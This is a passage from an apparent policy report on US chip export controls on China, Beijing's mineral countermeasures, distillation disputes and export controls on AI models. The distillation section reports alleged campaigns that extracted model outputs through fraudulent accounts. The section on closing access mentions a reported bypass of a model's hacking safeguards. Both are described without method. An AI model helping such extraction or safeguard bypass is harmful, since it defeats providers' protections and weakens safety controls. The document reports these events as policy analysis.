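The speeds of the H20 and H200 come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but Nvidia reduced the H20's calculating power just enough to comply with the rules. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower band begins, and its density is a little under the 3.2 that would have brought it under the controls despite its lower TPP.

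One weakness of the measure is that it leaves out memory. A model answering questions must read its parameters from memory for every piece of text it produces, so this work often depends more on fast memory than on fast calculation. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but, according to the Institute for Progress, highly competitive on price for some everyday uses of finished models.

The other weakness is that a fixed threshold grows stricter as chips improve. The B300, the best chip of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The A100's TPP was 4 per cent above the threshold, while the B300's is about 11 times the threshold. The same threshold that once kept China slightly behind the best American chips now keeps it far behind. This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because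 most training still uses numbers longer than 4 bits.

### Foreign factories, tools and memory

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200 in Taiwan. The United States controls such goods through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign-made chip if its makers used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from them, and if the chip is going to a restricted country, buyer or use. Since nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some American equipment, the rule lets the United States restrict sales between two foreign companies. The revision of October 2023 applied the chip version of this rule to dozens of countries besides China, because the Bureau of Industry and Security feared that buyers there would pass chips on. The revision also made licensing depend on where a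 buyer or its parent company has its headquarters. Sales to most of the added countries would normally get a licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent.

Chip controls would matter much less if China could make the chips itself, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricts the machines used to make them. Its companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the first controls on these machines. The most important are photolithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light, but a factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect very thin layers of material. In December 2024 the bureau added eight new entries to its control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and again extended its controls on foreign-made goods. On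 the same day it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members can buy American technology only with a licence.

The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. An H200 has six stacks, which together supply 4.8 terabytes of data per second. Chinese factories have trouble making either the stacks or the processors, and the Institute for Progress bases its low estimates of Chinese output on these two shortages. The estimates assume that America's allies keep and strengthen their own controls on chipmaking tools. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the tools China most needs, and bills in the Senate would force both countries to match the American rules.

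When businesses asked for more notice before such rules took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and machines. This is a good argument for speed, but the bureau was also admitting that a control is most valuable when it first takes effect, before anyone has prepared for it.

### From rationing the world to selling the H200

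In its last days, the Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide through the "diffusion" rule of January 2025. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed for its clients, compared the rule to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. The United States and its closest partners could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy nothing. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps on the total TPP they could install. The rule also controlled the parameters of certain AI models. In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for companies that manufacture and package chips, since a factory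 that knows little about its customers can end up making chips for a forbidden one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. This left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence, as the 2023 rule had required, to sell to buyers such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The department did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the requirement had been in force all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody has published a count of the chips that were shipped in the meantime. The guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

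The administration also changed course on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which amounted to a ban, but in July it said it would grant the licences. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The reversal had little commercial effect because Beijing was by then discouraging its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported sales of only about $50 million for the chip in the autumn quarter.

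On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 and a comparable AMD chip but exclude the B300 and the B30A, a half-strength B300 that Trump had already refused to let China have.

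An applicant must meet several conditions. Exports of any one product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, so if American customers have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list users in China and six other countries who will have remote access to the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. This requirement also raises revenue. The legal article *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the tests take place in the United States, where chips arriving from Taiwan are subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

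When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Kessler was defending his own policy when he made this prediction. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Beijing restricted imports, which soon left little chance to test it.

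### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on them in a foreign data centre and sending its data over the internet. The chips never enter China, so rules about shipping goods to China do not apply. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the diffusion rule, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of cloud companies such as Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had gained around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Patel's firm studies the industry closely, but these are an analyst's estimates, and no government has published figures to check them against.

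The Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026. In a statement quoted by Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the bureau said it wanted to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, which is unusual for an export rule but is consistent with Bessent's complaints about Commerce, the department that would normally lead.

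The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, a figure consistent with a Blackwell chip's performance on 8-bit numbers. The limit is also equivalent to about 758 H200s or 2,400 A100s. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

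The rules also cover chips already in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must seek permission if it later starts renting to a large Chinese customer. If the data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning and resolve it before shipping anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies beyond the immediate customer, so it also covers a company that rents the chips and trains models for a Chinese client.

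Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. American companies that operate in the five countries are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers, and describes new limits on whose designs chip factories may manufacture without a licence. The rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model parameters.

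A limit of 12 million TPP allows about 750 H200 chips, far fewer than frontier developers use. In mid-2025 the company xAI had about 200,000 Hopper chips in a single system. A customer willing to wait could still do substantial training within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. With 750 chips, the same training would take about five months. V3 was far behind the frontier by 2026, so the limit would slow a developer of the newest models much more.

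### What the controls have changed

Few effects of the controls have been measured. The best evidence comes from Nvidia's accounts, because companies must report their revenue truthfully. According to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), China and Hong Kong's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024 and under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. But in dollars, that revenue grew from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, two years after the first controls, because world demand for AI chips rose so fast and Nvidia kept finding designs it could legally sell. The Institute for Progress estimates that 1.46 million H20s had been installed by the end of 2025. Their combined raw computing speed equals that of about 218,000 H200s, which is more than that of all xAI's Hoppers,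 though the H20s are spread among many buyers.

The licensed H200 trade was small. In November 2026 Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. It said that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, unnamed sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. An American licence was therefore no longer the main obstacle. If the 600,000 figure is right, the idle chips amount to more than 5 per cent of all the Hopper and Blackwell computing power that the Institute for Progress estimated to exist at the end of 2025.

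Figures for Chinese production are estimates that outsiders make by modelling factories, and Chinese manufacturers have good reasons to hide both successes and failures. The Institute for Progress expected China to make 1 to 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. It found that the H200 calculates about a third faster than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027. It also cited a forecast that SMIC, the leading Chinese chip factory, would almost triple its output of processors for Huawei during 2026. These figures are consistent, since China could triple a small output and still fall further behind a larger competitor that was growing as fast.

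Smuggling is even harder to measure, because successful smugglers leave no record. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to take H100s and H200s to China, which proves that smuggling happens but not how much succeeds. The largest recent suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Global News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore has examined possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward, and Malaysia is also investigating. The diversion was still an allegation in reports from November 2026.

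Both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek. The company said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, and critics of the controls took this as proof that good engineering could make up for the lack of the best chips. But the H800 was one of the best chips for calculating, and Nvidia sold it legally until the 2023 revision. V3 therefore shows what the first rule failed to stop, but is weak evidence about the later ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the chip embargo troubled his company more than money did. He may have had reasons to complain about a shortage, but he was also admitting a weakness, so his statement is better evidence than an American official's praise of his own policy.

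The Institute for Progress says that the Chinese government made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them. DeepSeek also owned Nvidia Hopper chips and rented Blackwells. This account is second-hand, and one failed run is little evidence about Huawei's later chips, but it fits the think tank's view that Huawei's software is still less reliable than Nvidia's.

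### Do the controls buy time and leverage?

In the race models, a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. The controls are the American government's main tool for keeping such a lead. The Institute for Progress calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies used Blackwell's fastest format. The rule that followed was more restrictive because of its cap of one half. More computing power would let American companies train better models, run more experiments and eventually put more AI systems to work on AI research.

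None of those uses is safety work. A lead helps safety only if the government that holds it lets developers use some of that time for testing. Supporters can fairly answer that without a lead, developers would have no extra time for testing.

The United States has an advantage of 20 times or more in new chips but a lead of only months in models. Delay explains part of this gap, because the Chinese models that evaluators tested in 2026 were trained on chips from earlier years, among them H800s, H20s and rented machines. If the tool controls hold, the shortage could show more clearly in later models. Followers may also need much less computing power than leaders. It is not yet clear from the evidence which explanation matters more, and any promise that the controls will extend the American lead to years is a guess.

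The one good example of export controls serving as leverage is the truce of October 2025, in which each side suspended some of its restrictions. Controls have not yet been traded for AI safety measures. Under the January rule on the H200, Chinese buyers had to screen customers and the exporter had to protect American supply, but no one had to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Permission to buy chips is also a weak bargaining tool when the Chinese government tells its companies not to buy them. Offering chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory would probably give the United States more leverage, because China has fewer ways to replace them, but selling them would mean giving up the controls that most limit Chinese production.

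Chip controls give Washington leverage over Beijing, but a government that fears for its truce will hesitate to enforce them. Trump said in November that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on chips for Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Selling the chips also raises a contradiction that Chinese negotiators are unlikely to miss. If the chips would endanger American soldiers, Washington should not sell them at any price, so its willingness to sell them for a tariff suggests that the danger may be less grave than it said. A defender could reply that the H200 is an older chip and that the best Blackwell chips were excluded. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on where the government draws the line, and in 2025 the government moved it partly for financial reasons.

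### Self-sufficiency and the charge of containment

Critics warned from the beginning that the controls would create the competitors they were meant to hold back. In one of the 43 comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. Other commenters expected foreign manufacturers to redesign their goods to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it shared the concern about controls that other countries do not join, and it adjusted some details.

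The Institute for Progress answers that China was going to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. It argues that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so an American chip adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one, and that Beijing will reserve a market for Huawei in any case. Events in 2026 support the claim about Huawei. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out, which it would hardly have done if American supply were enough to make it relax. But this is also consistent with the critics' view that the shock of 2022 convinced Chinese leaders never to depend on Nvidia again. The think tank suggests that the controls may be "past the point of no return". If so, lifting them now would not end China's push for self-sufficiency, though that is little help in judging whether it was wise to impose them.

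The charge of containment bears more directly on safety talks. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. A foreign ministry would say something like this about almost any restriction, so the American texts are better evidence. According to the 2023 rule, national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in January 2026 that its conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". These passages give Chinese officials the same reason to distrust American proposals for restraint as Amodei's 2024 essay does, but unlike the essay, they are official policy.

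Supporters of the controls reply that China has kept talking. It agreed in May 2026 to restart the official dialogue while the chip rules were in force, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the November rule was issued. The controls may still limit what the talks can produce, because China can attend them without believing the American account of the danger. American participants can do little about this by insisting that safety and export policy are separate, because officials in Washington keep linking the two. A shared limit on computing power would be easier to defend in Beijing if it also applied to American data centres, which none of the chip rules does.

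## China's countermeasures and the separation of the two AI industries

The Chinese government can withhold metals and some simpler chips that American manufacturers need, although American AI developers do not depend on Chinese AI chips. China produces nearly all the world's gallium and leads in several other materials used in chips, magnets and weapons. Beijing began restricting these exports in 2023, and in October 2025 it claimed control over foreign goods that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. It has suspended its toughest measures under a truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. The two AI industries have continued to separate during the truce, partly because each government now blocks some purchases from the other country as well as some sales to it.

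### Metals, magnets and a rule modelled on Washington's

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips for radio equipment and power supplies. Germanium goes into infrared lenses and fibre-optic cables, and antimony into flame retardants, ammunition and some semiconductors. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. A ban on gallium is therefore the stronger threat, since antimony buyers can turn to other countries' mines.

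Rare earths are 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help the strong magnets in electric motors keep working when hot. Chip factories use rare earths in blocks of material called sputtering targets. A machine knocks atoms off these blocks to coat silicon with a thin layer.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban caused shortages, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). In April 2025, during the tariff war, China extended its licence requirement to seven rare earths.

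The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) went much further on 9 October 2025. Under its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts and sputtering targets from its own country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For example, if a German factory made a $2,000 motor containing $3 of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.15 per cent of its value, it would need a permit to sell the motor to a customer in Ohio or anywhere else outside China. Each seller would also have to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content.

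The ministry would in principle refuse permits to foreign armed forces, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by such a company. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, a category that includes every advanced AI chip, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses.

Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules in the controls: the foreign direct product rule, the rule on small amounts of controlled content, and the rule that extends restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies. The ministry called such controls an internationally common practice, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). The ministry's ability to trace a few dollars' worth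 of dysprosium through a chain of foreign factories was never tested, because it suspended the rule before the parts about foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December.

### What the truce exchanged

Under the truce of 30 October 2025, China suspended its October export controls, in effect in exchange for the United States suspending its extension of export controls to affiliates. The United States also cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, end its investigations of American chip companies, and let trade resume from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes older kinds of chips that manufacturers around the world need. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) does not list the American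 controls on advanced chips among the concessions.

The same document overstates how far China would relax its mineral controls. It claims that China would issue general licences amounting to the "de facto removal" of the controls imposed since 2023, but China kept its licensing system, which lets officials slow a shipment without announcing anything. American officials were still complaining of late rare-earth deliveries in September 2026.

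That month the two governments extended the truce by two months. According to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Washington had first considered three to six months, and Beijing had wanted an even longer extension. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar and former adviser to China's foreign ministry, is quoted in the article as saying that China could accept the short extension because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to ask for magnets again.

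The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had a separate deadline, 27 November 2026. Three days earlier, the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry suspended only the second clause of its 2024 notice. The first clause, which bans sales to American military users, stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute in Washington, made the same distinction in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), calling the decision "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

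| Chinese measure | Announced or begun | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to the American military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
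| Permits for foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Postponed to 11 January 2027 |

The ban on the three metals would return 17 days after the truce ends, so Beijing will know whether the tariffs have come back before it has to decide whether to let the ban return. The truce is already under strain. On 25 November, a day after the Chinese extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

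### Refusing American chips

Since about August 2025 the Chinese government has also made it hard for its own companies to buy Nvidia's chips. It first blocked purchases of the H20 without publishing a ban. In January 2026, in the week that Washington approved sales of the far stronger H200, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Customs officers were told that the chip could not enter the country. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*, which carries this Reuters account, adds that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion in total. The orders were almost three times Nvidia's inventory.

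Officials did not say what "necessary" meant. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests they were vague on purpose, so that they could relax the policy if Chinese models fell too far behind. Officials had also considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a quota of Chinese chips.

Protecting Huawei and other domestic manufacturers explains the long delay in chip imports better than some analysts' theory that Beijing was holding back orders to win concessions before Trump's visit. Trump visited in May, but around 600,000 chips were reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong in November. The government also supports Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that companies building chip factories in China must show that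 at least half their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and that the eventual goal is all of it. Naura, the largest Chinese supplier, increased its revenue by 30 per cent in the first half of 2025, though American restrictions on foreign tools probably also brought it customers.

Chinese AI developers bear much of the burden of Beijing's policy. They wanted the H200 because Chinese chips could run finished models but were much less suitable for training large ones. The policy therefore gives them more reason to seek abilities by other means, mainly by learning from American models.

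### The dispute over distillation

Distillation can be simple. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and having another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. The example comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work.

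American companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil them through false accounts and against the terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and others had it grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

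Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical data. Its exact totals are somewhat uncertain, because outsiders cannot check the logs and the resellers the developers allegedly used mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. But Anthropic could see more of the traffic than anyone else, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers.

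The American government took up the complaint in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of copying on an "industrial scale". In July he said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, according to The News' *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

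China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the US government of a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies, none of which it named, distil Chinese models. That would be easy to do and usually legal, since Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to use.

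It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The official's explanation is convenient for supporters of the chip controls, including Anthropic, because they can use it to account for good Chinese models without admitting that the controls have failed, but it may still be partly right. In the published examples, Chinese teams used distillation to add particular skills to models they already had, which is useful but far less than copying a whole model.

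If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, as American officials claim, Chinese developers need new American models to learn from, and an American pause would soon slow them too. American officials have not drawn this conclusion, though Bessent came close in September. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If China cannot get ahead, the United States has less reason to fear slowing down. If the Chinese account is right, the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing.

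The two governments might still reach a narrow agreement. When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended the practice in general but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no firm commitment. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop users from making biological weapons, and Beijing has its own reasons to worry about that.

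### Closing access to models

On 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went to a limited group of users. A directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

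Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted on a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the evidence and found that other public models could do the same. It supported the government's power to block unsafe models but said this case lacked a fair and transparent process. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

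The order set a precedent, although it was not aimed at China in particular and Anthropic did not sell its models there anyway. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight. A Chinese company that depended on an American model would conclude, as it had earlier about chips, that relying on American supply was risky.

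By July both governments were considering further barriers. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that American officials were exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese authorities were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. That idea was hard to reconcile with Xi's speech in Shanghai the week before, in which he presented China as the champion of open-source AI.

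These barriers would improve safety in some ways and reduce it in others. A company can withdraw or correct a closed model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If China kept its most dangerous models closed, terrorists would have more trouble getting them, but foreign scientists would also have more trouble examining them. American estimates of Chinese abilities rely heavily on tests of published models, and without those tests each side would have to guess more about the other.

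### People, money and research

The restrictions on people are older than those on models. In 2020 the United States barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. Since January 2025 the Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and required investors to report others. Early that year, American newspapers reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be arrested. Beijing also reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, because officials feared that expertise would leave the country, although Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

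Each of these measures makes unofficial meetings harder to hold. An organiser who cannot be sure of visas has to use a third country, which costs more and rules out a short visit to the laboratory where the work is done. Chinese company staff may need permission to attend, and those who get it are likely to be the people their government trusts most, who may also be the least willing to speak freely. Investment matters less directly, but organisers lose useful go-betweens as investors with money in both countries withdraw, because these investors travel often, know people on both sides and have a reason to make introductions.

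Export law also complicates unofficial talks between American and Chinese scientists. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even within the United States. While the June directive was in force, an American scientist could not have let a Chinese colleague try Fable 5 to see a dangerous behaviour. The directive also shut out Chinese citizens employed by American companies, who are often best able to explain each country's research to the other. Scientists can still discuss published work, but a cautious company lawyer may advise against anything more specific.

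Suspicion of spying also makes contact with Chinese colleagues personally risky. In November 2026 Nvidia's board investigated Jensen Huang after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised. Huang lost his post as chief executive and regained it on 23 November with Trump's help. Few engineers could expect a president to intervene for them, and some will now be more reluctant to have a private dinner with Chinese colleagues.

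### De-risking or decoupling

Bessent said in November that the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", The Straits Times reported. Decoupling would separate the two economies' supply chains, capital, research and technology, while de-risking would end only the ties that a rival could exploit. But almost any tie can look exploitable in a dispute, and AI involves many of them.

Bessent's description is fair for the economy as a whole. The two countries still trade soybeans, magnets and manufactured goods, and they are discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports from each side. They are much closer to decoupling in advanced AI. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were small and have stopped, and the best American models are officially unavailable there. One government or the other dislikes much of the remaining exchange in models, in which Chinese developers reach American models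 through resellers and American companies adopt cheap Chinese open-weight models.

Mutual dependence has kept both governments from their most damaging measures, but not from lesser ones. In October 2025 each suspended a rule that could have disrupted thousands of the other's companies. In November 2026 Beijing threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on foreign data centres, but then extended the suspension of its mineral ban. Washington issued that rule, and later announced the new tariff, despite its dependence on Chinese minerals.

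The minerals may not fully explain China's patience. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing saw divisions in the American administration and had good reason to protect its relationship with the president. She thought new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

This kind of restraint also tends to weaken over time. Mineral bans push buyers to find other suppliers, and threats of bans do so almost as much. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) noted that Western governments were paying for new refining, though none of the plants would produce much within a year. China is likewise replacing Nvidia. Each side becomes freer to act as it becomes less dependent, so the present balance is a poor guide to how either would behave in five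 years.

The truce expires on January 10, just after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in that Congress to press the administration for stricter controls on advanced chips.

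## What unofficial dialogue did for nuclear arms control

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do without most defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Scientists from the two countries had discussed such a limit in private since 1964, and supporters of unofficial talks on AI cite this precedent more than any other. The talks very probably changed the minds of some influential Soviet scientists. Their effect on Soviet policy is harder to show, because the leaders who set it left little record of their reasons.

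### From a village in Canada to the ABM Treaty

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with funding from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other chance to talk about security, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) argues that the scientists also needed a smaller forum. At the 1960 Moscow conference they proposed a Soviet–American study group, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side until 1975. The Ford Foundation began paying for the group in 1963, and it first met in June 1964, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' guide to the group's papers.

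Its main subject was anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists thought them dangerous even though they were defensive. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. Without a defence, the attacker would face 200 missiles in return. If it has interceptors that can stop 200, it might escape unharmed, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first. The victim's cheapest remedy is to build more missiles. With 1,200, it would have 400 left after the same attack, and 200 would get past the interceptors. The attacker would then face as much damage as it did without a defence, and the victim would have 200 more missiles.

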